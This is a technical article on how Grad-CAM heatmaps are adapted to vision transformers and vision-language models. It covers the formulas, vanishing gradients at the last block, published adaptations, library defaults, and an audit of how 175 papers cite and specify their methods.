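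Averaging over patches is the direct counterpart of the CNN formula. The [CLS] version takes its weights from the [CLS] token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image, and applies them to the patch tokens. This makes sense only if a channel represents roughly the same thing in both kinds of token.

At the output of the last block, the gradient used in the [CLS] version is the classifier's weight vector for the class, apart from a final normalisation. The sum $\sum_k \alpha_k^{\text{CLS}} F_{ik}$ is then the score, without the bias, that patch $i$ would receive if the classifier were applied to that patch instead of [CLS]. Such a map may outline the object well, but the model's actual score does not depend on any of the values in the map.

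The head output has 64 channels in each of 12 heads, so the author must also combine the heads. One can add them up before or after the ReLU:

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\sum_k \alpha_{hk}\,O^h_{ik}\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_i = \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{hk}\,O^h_{ik}\Big)$$

Whether the ReLU is applied before or after adding the heads together can change which patch looks more important. Suppose two heads give one patch the values 3 and −2 and another patch the values 1 and 1. Adding first gives totals of 1 and 2, so the second patch looks more important. Applying the ReLU first sets the −2 to zero, which gives totals of 3 and 2, so the first patch looks more important.

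For the attention matrix, a common approach keeps only the row of [CLS], which shows how much [CLS] draws on each patch, and treats the heads as channels. Each head then has a single weight:

$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial S^h_{0i}}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_h S^h_{0i}\Big)$$

This is the formula Wall and colleagues give for cross-attention, applied here to the [CLS] row. Their general formula for heads also sums over channels, which a single row of attention weights doesn't have.

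The last step maps the scores back onto the image. The author drops the [CLS] entry and writes the remaining 196 scores into a 14×14 grid, row by row from the top left, the order in which the model cut the patches. DeiT, a widely used ViT, has an extra distillation token that the author must also remove, and some other models have no [CLS] token. Wall and colleagues stress that reshaping is only for display and does not show that the model represents space internally. Software can enlarge the grid by interpolating or by repeating the nearest value. Repeating the nearest value leaves the squares visible, which gives a more accurate impression of the resolution.

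### Why gradients vanish in the last block

In a standard ViT, the patch average fails at the output of the last block. Let $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the tokens that leave this block. The final normalisation works on each token separately and the classifier reads only $x_0$, so the score is a function of $x_0$ alone:

$$y^c = f_c(x_0) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,N$$

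Every patch-average weight is therefore zero, so the whole map is zero too. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed this out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* when they looked for a way to run Grad-CAM on a ViT as a baseline for their own method.

The same argument applies to earlier points in the block. After the attention step, every operation works on one token at a time, so a change in a patch token can no longer affect [CLS]. The patch gradients are therefore also zero for the MLP output, the normalised tokens before the MLP and the head output. Rescaling an all-zero map to the range from 0 to 1 would divide zero by zero, and the displayed result depends on how the software handles that case.

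Shahi and Bagale's description of their pneumonia heatmaps has the same problem, because it combines the output of the last block with weights averaged over the patches. On a ViT-B/16 that classifies from [CLS] alone, this gives a blank map, so presumably either their model or their code differs from the description.

A map from before the last attention step escapes the problem, because attention is the operation that carries information from the patches to [CLS]. In head $h$, the [CLS] row of the output is $o_0^h = \sum_j S^h_{0j} v_j^h$, where $v_j^h$ is the value of token $j$. If $g^h$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $o_0^h$, then

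$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial S^h_{0j}} = g^h \cdot v_j^h$$

The [CLS] row of the attention matrix thus has useful gradients even in the last block, while the rows that belong to patches have none. A normalised patch token $F_j$ affects the score in two ways, through its value and through its key:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_j} = \sum_h S^h_{0j}\left[W_V^h g^h + \frac{g^h\cdot(v_j^h - o_0^h)}{\sqrt{64}}\,W_K^h q_0^h\right]$$

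Here $W_V^h$ and $W_K^h$ are the matrices that turn tokens into values and keys, and $q_0^h$ is the query of [CLS]. The first term in the brackets reflects a change in the patch's value, and the second a change in how much attention the patch receives. Neither term is zero in general, but both are multiplied by $S^h_{0j}$, so a patch that receives almost no attention from [CLS] in any head adds almost nothing to the average.

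In earlier blocks, all six tensors have usable gradients because later attention steps still connect the patches to [CLS]. The problem also disappears if the classifier takes the average of the patch tokens as input instead of [CLS]. If a single linear layer directly follows that average, the CNN proof that Grad-CAM equals CAM also applies to the model's last grid of tokens.

### The number of maps for one model

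One can now count the options for ViT-B/16. Four of the tensors are plain arrays of tokens, and each allows two kinds of weights. The attention matrix and the head output also allow two kinds each. Wall and colleagues include one further map per layer, the raw attention from [CLS] to the patches, averaged over heads and without any gradient. Over 12 layers this gives

$$12 \times (4\times 2 + 2\times 2 + 1) = 156$$

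The total excludes several choices described above. Counting whether heads are combined before or after the ReLU raises it to 204. Also counting whether the gradient-based maps target the class score or its probability raises it to 396. Some of these maps are useless, such as the four blank ones in the last block, but an author who has not done the derivation has no reason to exclude them in advance.

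Wall and colleagues computed the basic set for a single photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, using a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They targeted the top predicted class, which was correct. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like the inverse of the object. Maps from intermediate layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer, some of which were nearly blank for the reason derived above.

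They describe the demonstration as an illustration, not a benchmark. One photograph is enough to prove that the maps can differ for the same image, class and model, but not to establish how often this happens or that intermediate layers are better in general. The example supports their concern that an author could choose the most convincing map, knowingly or not, and a reader would have no way to tell.

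### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models take an image and a text, and the gradient target is usually a score for how well the two match. Some, such as CLIP, encode the image and the text separately and compare the resulting vectors. Their image encoder can be an ordinary ViT, so all the options above remain available. The text affects the heatmap only through the gradient target.

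Other models, such as BLIP, merge the two inputs by cross-attention. The queries come from the words and the keys and values come from the image, so the attention matrix has one row per word and one column per image token. Multiplying this matrix by the values produces one vector per word, and every later tensor in the block also has one row per word. So only two of the six tensors, the normalised image tokens that enter the block and the cross-attention matrix, have a patch axis that one could reshape into a grid.

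The cross-attention matrix allows a separate heatmap for each word. If $y$ is the matching score and $S^h_{ji}$ is the attention from word $j$ to patch $i$, the weights and the map are

$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial S^h_{ji}}, \qquad L_{j,i} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\,S^h_{ji}\Big)$$

One variant takes the weights from the row of the text's own [CLS] token, so $\alpha_{h,0}$ replaces $\alpha_{h,j}$, but the map still shows the attention of word $j$. This avoids another case of vanishing gradients. If the model computes the matching score from the text-side [CLS], the row for "dog" in the last cross-attention layer changes only the output for "dog", which no longer affects the score, so the gradient for that row is zero.

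Wall and colleagues show the effect on a BLIP model with the caption "A dog on a white bed". They took the score for a positive match as the target and made one map per word and layer. The patterns differed between words, and between layers for the same word. Intermediate layers tended to give more compact maps, while in later layers the maps for words other than [CLS] became diffuse or vanished. This is again one example, but the last observation follows from the structure of the model. Because the maps differ by word, a single Grad-CAM map for a caption depends on which words the author selected or averaged, including function words such as "a" and "on".

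### Thirteen published adaptations

In their audit, Wall and colleagues found 13 papers that introduced or sufficiently specified their own way of adapting Grad-CAM to a ViT. Six of the adaptations are based on token features and seven on attention maps.

The token-feature group has six papers: CLIP-ES, which segments images with CLIP; SE-ViT, which classifies lung nodules; *Principles of Visual Tokens for Efficient Video Understanding* (2025); *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer with Adaptive Token Tuning* (2024); *CLIP as RNN* (2024); and *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025). All except SE-ViT and the adversarial-attack paper keep the classical procedure, treating the embedding dimension as the channel dimension.

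#### CLIP-ES and its softmax target

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, take the tokens that enter the last attention step of CLIP's image encoder, which avoids the blank map. They changed the target because maps for one class often spilled over onto another, such as from a boat onto the water. Instead of the raw score $y^c$ for the text that names class $c$, they use its probability $p^c$ after a softmax over all the texts. If $\alpha_k^c$ is the patch-average weight for the raw score, their formula simplifies to

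$$w_k^c = p^c\sum_{c'\neq c}p^{c'}\big(\alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^{c'}\big), \qquad L_i^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c F_{ik}\Big)$$

This is the same contrast between classes that a probability target produces on a CNN. With CLIP, the author also chooses which classes compete by writing the texts. Lin and colleagues added background classes related to the objects, such as water and railway tracks, and measured the overlap between the maps and the labelled objects on the PASCAL VOC 2012 training images. The mean overlap rose from 49.4% with raw scores to 53.3% with a softmax over the dataset's 20 classes, and to 58.6% with the background classes. For trains alone, it rose from 43.8% to 57.5%. A reader without the list of texts therefore cannot recompute the map, even with the right formula and layer.

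Lin and colleagues also changed the score by replacing [CLS] with the average of the patch tokens. With [CLS], the overlap was only 43.8%. They suggest that [CLS] concentrates on the patches that contribute most to recognition, while an average treats all patches equally. The change suits their goal of complete object masks, but the resulting map explains the modified score, not the one CLIP normally uses to compare images and texts.

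#### SE-ViT and its token weights

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Vision Transformer for Lung Nodule Classification* (2025) averages gradients along the other axis. Where Grad-CAM has one weight per channel, SE-ViT has one weight per token. In Wall and colleagues' account, with $D$ channels and $F_i$ as the full vector of token $i$, the formulas are

$$w_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad \text{Map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i F_i\Big)$$

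The formula as printed does not produce a heatmap, because it sums over the tokens and leaves a vector of $D$ channel values with no positions. Summing over channels instead, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\sum_k F_{ik})$, would give one number per patch, but nothing in the paper confirms that the code does this. Even then, the result might not be useful if the features came from a normalised tensor, because normalisation sets the mean of each token's channels to zero before the learned scale and offset. SE-ViT removes [CLS] and explains why, but Wall and colleagues could not determine which tensor it uses or how it computes the final heatmap.

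#### Attention maps in Chefer's baseline and ALBEF

Chefer and colleagues describe their Grad-CAM baseline in words only. They treat the [CLS] token of the last attention layer as the feature map and leave out [CLS] itself, which they call "the best way we found". The most natural reading is the formula above with one weight per head, applied to the last layer:

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial S^h_{0m}}\Big]S^h_{0i}\Big)$$

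The wording does not make clear whether they average the gradients this way or how they combine the heads. The paper's main contribution is a different method, which multiplies the gradient of each attention matrix by a separately computed relevance score, keeps the positive part and then combines all layers by matrix multiplication. Citing the paper as the source of a heatmap is therefore ambiguous unless the citing author says which of the two methods produced it.

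*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the vision-language model ALBEF and two Grad-CAM variants for it. Selvaraju is also the first author of the original Grad-CAM paper. The first variant uses the [CLS] row of self-attention in the last layer of the image encoder, targets the similarity of the separately encoded image and text, and averages the heatmaps over heads. The second uses cross-attention in the third layer of the part that merges the two inputs, targets the matching score $s_{\text{itm}}$, and averages the heatmaps over heads and words.

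Li and colleagues do not print a formula either. The closest written version is in *Plug-and-Play VQA* (2022), a system for answering questions about images. In that form, with $H$ heads and $M$ text tokens, the cross-attention variant is

$$L_i = \frac{1}{HM}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial s_{\text{itm}}}{\partial S^h_{ji}}\Big)S^h_{ji}$$

The self-attention variant has the same structure but uses the [CLS] row instead of the words. It is unclear from ALBEF's description whether it also sets negative gradients to zero.

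Li and colleagues tested both variants on RefCOCO+, a dataset in which a phrase such as "green shirt" refers to one region of a photograph. On the validation set, the self-attention variant led to the right region for 51.58% of the phrases and the cross-attention variant for 58.46%. Among the cross-attention layers, the third was the most accurate. Accuracy on this task is a reasonable basis for choosing a layer when the goal is to find the region that a phrase describes, but it does not measure faithfulness.

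#### The nine other adaptations

The remaining attention-map adaptations are *Enhancing Prompt Generation with Adaptive Refinement for Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025), *IteRPrimE* (2025), *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding* (2024) and *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation from Off-the-shelf Vision-Language Models* (2024). The table follows Wall and colleagues' account and puts all nine in one notation. $G$ is the gradient of the target with respect to an entry of the source tensor, and a bar marks an average over patches.

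| Adaptation | Source tensor | Gradient target | Score of patch $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Principles of Visual Tokens* | MLP features in the final blocks | Score of the true class | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \bar G_k F_{ik})$, averaged over space and time |
| *CLIP as RNN* | Normalised tokens before the last attention step | Softmax of image-text similarities | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \bar G_k F_{ik})$ |
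| *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* | Image-encoder activations, exact location unclear | Image-text similarity | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \bar G_k F_{ik})$ |
| *Adaptive Token Tuning* | Intermediate features, exact location unclear | Not given in the audit | $\sum_k G_{ik}F_{ik}$, then a norm within each patch |
| *Plug-and-Play VQA* | Cross-attention matrix | Image-text similarity | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_j\sum_h \max(0,G^h_{ji})\,S^h_{ji}$ |
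| *Enhancing Prompt Generation* | Cross-attention matrix | Matching score | $G^h_{ji}S^h_{ji}$, averaged in two steps |
| *IteRPrimE*, basic version | Cross-attention matrix | Matching objective | $\max(0,G_{ji})\,S_{ji}$, averaged over words |
| *Investigating Compositional Challenges* | Attention map of unclear type | Similarity or matching score | $\mathrm{ReLU}(G_i S_i)$ |
| *Emergent Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* | Class attention map of unclear origin | Matching loss | $\max(0,G_i)\,S_i$ |

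Some differences in the last column are smaller than they look. Attention weights are never negative, so setting negative gradients to zero gives the same result as setting negative products to zero. The result does depend on whether this happens before or after averaging over heads and words, as in the earlier example with two heads. The norm in *Adaptive Token Tuning* has a larger effect because it discards the sign, so a patch with strong evidence against the class scores as high as one with equally strong evidence for it.

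The last row uses a matching loss, which is lower when the match is better. Raising an entry with a positive gradient therefore makes the match worse, so the formula as written keeps the attention that works against the class. The paper's code may use the opposite sign, but a reader cannot tell from the formula.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Most of the attention-map adaptations multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. Wall and colleagues consider this related to Grad-CAM but distinct from the classical method, which averages the gradients first.

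Classical Grad-CAM and the elementwise product of attention and gradient can rank patches differently, even with one head and two patches. If the attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and their gradients are 1 and 4, classical Grad-CAM multiplies both attention weights by the average gradient, 2.5. This gives 1.5 and 1.0, so the first patch scores higher. The elementwise products are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second patch scores higher. Classical Grad-CAM's single weight per head sets how much that head contributes but leaves the pattern within it unchanged. For one head with a positive weight, the map is therefore the raw attention rescaled.

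The elementwise product is closer to HiResCAM, and it shares some of that method's advantages. By the derivation above, the gradient of $S^h_{0j}$ is $g^h\cdot v_j^h$, so the products for the [CLS] row satisfy

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N} S^h_{0j}\,\big(g^h\cdot v_j^h\big) = g^h\cdot o_0^h$$

The products divide the head's first-order effect on the score exactly among the tokens. This gives the product its own justification, but only for a single attention step and a linear approximation of everything after it. The products no longer add up to the full effect if an author removes the negative ones or drops the share of [CLS].

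The products are also harder to read as evidence because the weights in a row must add up to 1, so one weight cannot rise unless others fall. In the example, the first patch has a positive product of 0.6, yet moving attention towards it and away from the second patch would lower the score. The product describes what a patch currently contributes, not how the score would change if the model attended to it more.

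Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, propose a newer adaptation, BiCAM, that keeps the negative values. For each head it multiplies the values by the gradient at the [CLS] output and then by the attention weights. It adds up the heads and the last two thirds of the layers, drops [CLS] and applies no ReLU:

$$L_j = \sum_{l}\sum_h \tilde S^{h,l}_{0j}\,\big(g^{h,l}\cdot v_j^{h,l}\big), \qquad \tilde S_{0j}^{h,l} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{e_{0j}^{h,l}}{T}\right)$$

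Here $l$ runs over the selected layers, $e_{0j}^{h,l}$ is the attention value before the softmax, and $T$ is a temperature, with values above 1 making the weights more even. At $T=1$ the formula is the product of attention and gradient. Su and Luo use $T=2$, so the weights in the map differ from those the model used, and the equality above no longer holds.

They chose these settings by testing alternatives on PASCAL VOC 2012 with a ViT-B/16. The overlap with labelled objects was 0.370 with the last eight layers, 0.284 with all 12 and 0.149 with the last layer alone. Overlap was lowest, at 0.105, with $T=1$, the setting with the clearest mathematical meaning, although a faithfulness score based on removing patches hardly changed (0.447 compared with 0.463).

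## How papers describe, cite and justify Grad-CAM on transformers

Most papers that apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer cite no source for the adaptation. In the audit by Wall and colleagues, 114 of 175 papers (65%) cite only work on CNNs or no Grad-CAM work, although the CNN formula allows well over a hundred different maps on an ordinary ViT. Only 26 papers (15%) justify the adaptation or follow earlier work that does. These figures describe citations, and the audit has less evidence on how many papers name the layer, source tensor and gradient target in their own text.

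### How Wall and colleagues selected and coded the papers

On 17 April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers containing "Grad-CAM", or its full name, together with "Vision Transformer" or "ViT". They started from 2021 because ViTs appeared in late 2020. They kept only papers from three open-access sources: the Computer Vision Foundation's repository, which covers conferences such as CVPR, ICCV and WACV; the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference; and the journal IEEE Access. They screened the remaining 550 or so candidates by hand, since a paper can mention both terms without applying Grad-CAM to a ViT. They also added papers from elsewhere if a surveyed paper relied on them for a ViT adaptation. The final corpus has 175 papers.

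Wall and colleagues use both search terms broadly. "Grad-CAM" includes related methods such as Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM, as well as Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which need no gradients. They excluded papers that used only the original CAM. "ViT" means any model that works at least partly on image tokens, including CLIP, BLIP and Swin. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within local windows and has no [CLS] token.

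They read all 175 papers and recorded each one's venue, year, model type, task and use of the heatmap. They also recorded whether each paper cites Grad-CAM work for CNNs and whether it cites work that applies Grad-CAM to ViTs. In their coding table, an asterisk marks a ViT citation that a paper mentions only in passing, without clearly adopting the method. They counted 165 papers that use purely token-based models and 10 that use hybrids of CNN and transformer. Of the 175 papers, 54 study vision-language models and 121 deal with ordinary vision tasks, mostly classification and segmentation.

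The table lists 8 papers from 2021, 10 from 2022, 43 from 2023, 63 from 2024, 40 from 2025 and 11 from early 2026. Wall and colleagues suggest that the fall after 2024 may reflect a move to explanation methods designed for transformers. A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that the table has 18 NeurIPS papers from 2024 but none from 2025. Without NeurIPS, the counts for those two years are 45 and 40.

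### What the papers cite

Wall and colleagues sort the papers into five groups.

| Source given for the heatmap | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or related work for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| The paper's own adaptation, or an earlier one that it follows | 26 | 15% |
| An earlier ViT adaptation, but no statement that the paper uses it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the software library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
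| No Grad-CAM work | 13 | 7% |

For a ViT that classifies from [CLS], citing the original Grad-CAM paper is not enough to establish how the map was computed. Applying the CNN procedure literally to the last block gives a blank map, so anyone who published a usable heatmap must have changed something that the citation does not specify.

The same citation may be enough for transformers such as Swin, which average their patch tokens before a linear classifier, because the CAM proof covers their last grid of tokens. The coding table labels most models only "ViT", which does not show how they compute the predicted class, so it is unclear how many of the 101 papers have this mathematical support but don't mention it.

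Bousselham (2024) takes a much stricter view than most of these authors. The paper, which introduces an explanation method for ViTs called LeGrad, says that methods designed for CNNs are not directly applicable to ViTs, and gives Grad-CAM's reliance on convolutional layers as an example. This is true of the original procedure but not of the formula, which needs only an array with positions and channels. Wall and colleagues accept that Grad-CAM can work on a ViT, but object that the name alone doesn't identify a procedure.

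Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 define the adaptations described in the previous section and 13 follow one of them. Eight follow ALBEF, three follow Chefer and colleagues, one follows CLIP-ES, and one follows *Plug-and-Play VQA*. None of the 26 follows the other nine adaptations. The supplement to the audit and the coding table both list two papers that adopt the method of *Plug-and-Play VQA*, which would bring the total to 27, still 15%.

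Of the papers that follow a published adaptation, 11 follow ALBEF or Chefer and colleagues, but neither of those two papers prints a formula for its Grad-CAM variant. Readers may therefore not be able to recompute a map even when it follows a published adaptation.

A paper is counted among the 26 if it gives a reason for its procedure, describes the procedure well enough, or follows a paper that does either. Probably fewer than 26 give a reason to think the procedure suits their model, but the audit does not count those papers separately.

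Most papers in this group study vision-language models. By a count from the coding table, 20 of the 54 vision-language papers (37%) define or follow an adaptation, including both followers of *Plug-and-Play VQA*, compared with 7 of the other 121 (6%). One reason is probably that authors using cross-attention must decide which words and which layer to use, and ALBEF provided a ready-made way to do so. Authors working with an image classifier can get a heatmap from a software library without noticing that it involves a choice.

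### What the descriptions leave out

The best evidence on missing details comes from the 13 adaptation papers, because Wall and colleagues worked through the formulas in each. These papers should be among the best documented in the corpus, yet the audit lists 8 of the 13 as unclear on at least one of four points.

| Unclear point | Adaptation papers named | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source tensor | 5 | *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* uses activations from a chosen layer but does not say where in the layer |
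| Treatment of [CLS] | 3 | *Adaptive Token Tuning* does not say whether its feature array includes [CLS] |
| Averaging and aggregation | 5 | Chefer and colleagues do not say how they combine the heads |
| Gradient target | 2 | *IteRPrimE* refers to an output objective and gives the matching score as an example |

The entry for SE-ViT is doubtful. The main text lists it among the papers with unclear treatment of [CLS], but according to the supplement, SE-ViT explicitly removes the token. SE-ViT is still unclear about the source tensor and how it aggregates the scores, so the total of eight does not change.

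The treatment of [CLS] may look like a minor detail, but it can decide whether there is a map at all. At the output of the last block of a standard ViT, only [CLS] has a nonzero gradient. If the code averages gradients over all $N+1$ tokens instead of the $N$ patches, the weight of channel $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ik}} = \frac{1}{N+1}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{0k}}$$

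Rescaling removes the factor $1/(N+1)$, so the printed heatmap is identical to the one that uses [CLS] gradients as weights. Removing [CLS] before averaging gives a blank map. Both procedures could be described as averaging the gradients over the tokens.

Removing the wrong token causes a different error. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and the grid has 196 cells, so the code must leave one out. If it keeps the first 196, the top left cell shows [CLS] and every patch score moves one cell (16 image pixels) to the right. Scores from the right edge reappear at the left edge of the next row. A reader would struggle to see this in a smooth heatmap.

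The order of averaging also matters for methods that multiply attention by its gradient, so the description "we average over heads" can fit two different results. Suppose a patch has attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in two heads, with gradients of 1 and −1. Multiplying within each head and then averaging gives (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Averaging the weights and the gradients first gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, and the patch disappears from the map.

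A paper that does not name the source tensor leaves even more for readers to decide. To recompute a heatmap from *Investigating Compositional Challenges*, a reader would first have to choose the type of attention, the head, and whether and how to average over words.

There is no comparable tally for the other 162 papers. Wall and colleagues write that they also coded reporting detail, but their coding table has no column for it, and they do not report how many papers name a layer, a tensor or a target. They conclude from reading all the papers that most lack a full mathematical or implementation-level account. The citation pattern makes this plausible, but readers cannot check it from the published table.

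### Citations that do not show what the authors did

The 18 papers in the third group cite a ViT adaptation without stating that they use it. Wall and colleagues counted a paper as following an earlier method only if its text clearly indicated that it used, followed or implemented that method. This rule makes a large difference to the counts for the best-known works. In the corpus, 17 papers mention Chefer and colleagues without adopting their Grad-CAM variant, and 3 adopt it. ALBEF has 16 mentions and 8 adoptions.

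Such a citation is especially hard to interpret when it refers to Chefer and colleagues, because their paper contains both a Grad-CAM baseline and their own method. If the heatmap beside the citation is labelled "Grad-CAM", it is reasonable to guess that the author used the baseline, but the author could equally have run a software library and cited the paper out of courtesy.

The strict rule may understate how many papers used a documented method. If all 18 papers used the work they cite, the share with a documented adaptation would rise from 15% to 25%. Adding the 17 papers that used pytorch-grad-cam would bring it to 35%. Even with both groups counted, about two thirds of the corpus has no source that deals with transformers.

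### The defaults in pytorch-grad-cam

The group of 17 is less uniform than its description suggests. According to the coding table, 14 of these papers also cite Grad-CAM work for CNNs, and 7 of those 14 mention a ViT adaptation in passing. The table marks one paper as only "possibly" using the library. For all 17 papers, the library is the most specific source for their heatmaps, so its documentation is the best guide to what they did.

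The library, written by Jacob Gildenblat and other contributors, computes Grad-CAM and related maps for PyTorch models. The current package page, grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists `blocks[-1].norm1` as a common choice of layer for a ViT. This layer outputs the normalised tokens that enter attention in the last block. The user also supplies a short function that removes [CLS] and arranges the other tokens in a grid. The library applies this function to both activations and gradients, then averages the gradients over the grid. The default for a ViT-B/16 is therefore the patch-average map from these tokens, one of the 156 maps in the basic count for that model.

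An older version of the grad-cam package page, *Class Activation Map methods implemented in Pytorch*, justifies its choice of layer by noting that the patch tokens output by the last block have zero gradients. Wall and colleagues object that the library provides no theoretical justification for Grad-CAM on transformers. The zero gradients explain why a map computed at the last block's output is blank, which justifies avoiding that output, but they give no reason to think that the values at the recommended layer measure what each patch contributes to the score.

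The same documentation recommends the corresponding layer for Swin, although Swin has no [CLS] token and its last patch tokens have useful gradients. pytorch_grad_cam's tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace 🤗 Image Classification Models*, which covers models from the Hugging Face model-sharing platform, uses different layers from the documentation for both ViT and Swin. MMPretrain, a separate toolbox for image models, matches the documentation for ViT and the tutorial for Swin.

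| Documentation | Layer for a ViT | Layer for Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Package page of pytorch-grad-cam | Normalised tokens before attention in the last block | Normalised tokens before attention in the last block |
| Hugging Face tutorial of pytorch-grad-cam | Output of the second-to-last block | Final normalised tokens, just before averaging |
| MMPretrain | Normalised tokens before attention in the last block | Final normalised tokens, just before averaging |

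The two layers suggested for a ViT can give different heatmaps, even though the package page's layer only normalises the output of the tutorial's layer. Suppose every number in one patch token is ten times the corresponding number in another. Normalisation makes the two tokens practically identical, so both patches get the same score at the package page's layer. At the tutorial's layer, the larger token's weighted sum is ten times as large.

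For Swin, the choice of layer also determines whether a paper can justify Grad-CAM with the proof that it equals CAM. The proof applies at the final normalised tokens, because only averaging and a linear classifier follow them. It doesn't apply at the layer from the package page, because an attention step and a small network still lie between that layer and the average. A paper that reports "Grad-CAM on Swin, using pytorch-grad-cam" could have used either layer.

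Developers also copy the library's code into other software. For example, the satellite-image toolbox aitlas has its own Grad-CAM module based on pytorch-grad-cam. Authors who use such a module may not name the original library, and later changes to the original may not reach the copy.

### Whether naming the library, version and layer is enough

If papers named the library and the layer, readers would know much of what the typical paper leaves out. In the library's standard Grad-CAM class, the layer name determines the source tensor, and the code determines how the channel weights are computed. The version matters less for the choice of ViT layer, since the older and current package pages recommend the same one. But the older page lists 7 methods and the page for release 1.5.7 lists 19, and the two versions use different argument names for the layer and the target class.

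The reference list usually doesn't show which version of the software a paper used. The developers' suggested citation, which is worded the same on both pages, gives the year 2021 and no version number. A 2026 paper that copies this citation appears to use five-year-old software, regardless of which version its authors installed.

Several settings would still be missing, most importantly the gradient target. According to the pytorch_grad_cam tutorial, users normally take the score before the softmax, but the library can also use the probability. The author also has to say which class the map explains, since the predicted class and the true class differ whenever the model makes a mistake.

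Users must also supply the function that arranges tokens in a grid. In the examples for a standard ViT, this function drops the first token and fills a 14×14 grid, but other models have additional tokens or different grids, such as the 12×12 grid of the tutorial's ViT. The developers say that one of the most common questions from users is how to apply the package to a particular model, so it is risky to assume that every author used the function from the examples.

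If the user passes several layers, the library averages their maps, which the grad-cam page recommends for users who are unsure which layer will work best. Two smoothing options also change the map. One averages maps over flipped and brightness-adjusted copies of the image, which takes six times as long. The other replaces the plain sum over channels with the first principal component of the weighted activations, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. The result no longer follows the Grad-CAM formula. The documentation presents both options as ways to get nice-looking maps that fit the objects better, so they could make a model appear to focus on an object more closely than the unsmoothed map suggests.

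For a standard ViT classifier, all of this can fit into one sentence: "We used the GradCAM class of pytorch-grad-cam 1.5.7 on the normalised tokens before attention in the last block of ViT-B/16, with the pre-softmax score of the predicted class as target, [CLS] removed, a 14×14 grid and no smoothing." Another researcher could recompute the map from this sentence, the exact model weights and the image preprocessing, but that would not show that the map is suitable for the model. For adaptations that use attention matrices, the author also has to describe rows, heads and words.

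### How reliable the audit's figures are

The main result is fairly robust to errors in classifying individual papers, as the generous count of 35% shows, but the finer distinctions are less certain. Many papers did not fully specify their method, so Wall and colleagues inferred the likely tensor, target and aggregation from the text, figures, appendices and cited works. They write that they did this conservatively and left ambiguous cases unresolved. They do not say how many people coded each paper, and they report no measure of agreement between coders. A second team might therefore separate "mentions" from "follows" differently.

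The published table also contains some questionable entries. Judging by their titles, InceptionNeXt, OverLoCK and nnMobileNet present convolutional networks, nnMobileNet++ presents a hybrid, and Vim4Path involves Mamba, another type of sequence model. The table labels nnMobileNet as Swin and the other four as ViT. These papers may belong in the corpus because they also show heatmaps of transformers for comparison, but then the label describes the rival model instead of the proposed one. The count of 165 purely token-based models therefore probably overstates how many such models the papers propose. In such comparisons, a missing specification would matter even more, because a difference between two heatmaps could come from how Grad-CAM was adapted to the transformer.

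The citation data are also inconsistent. The 13 papers that supposedly cite no Grad-CAM work appear to include two that the table records as referring to ALBEF without a direct citation. The supplement lists 13 works that adopt ALBEF's method, compared with 8 in the main text. The five additional works are not in the coding table. One is *Winsor-CAM*, which Wall and Wang developed with two co-authors, and another is listed both as adopting ALBEF and as merely mentioning it. This looks like a mistake in the reference numbers. The other eight works match the main text.

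Wall and colleagues describe their corpus, drawn from a few venues, as a bounded snapshot rather than a census. It leaves out most medical journals and the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML, so the percentages may not hold there. The search terms could also miss papers on CLIP or BLIP that never use the words "Vision Transformer" or "ViT". At least one inclusion is hard to explain by the stated rules. *IteRPrimE*, one of the 13 adaptations, appeared at the AAAI conference, which is not among the three sources, and the supplement records no surveyed paper that cites it.

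Citations are also an imperfect measure of what authors knew and did. A paper may name its layer and target even if it cites only Selvaraju and colleagues, and a paper that cites ALBEF may not specify which variant it used. Wall and colleagues judged the papers by their text and cited methods, so some of the heatmaps they consider underspecified may be reproducible from published code.

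## What the heatmaps are used for

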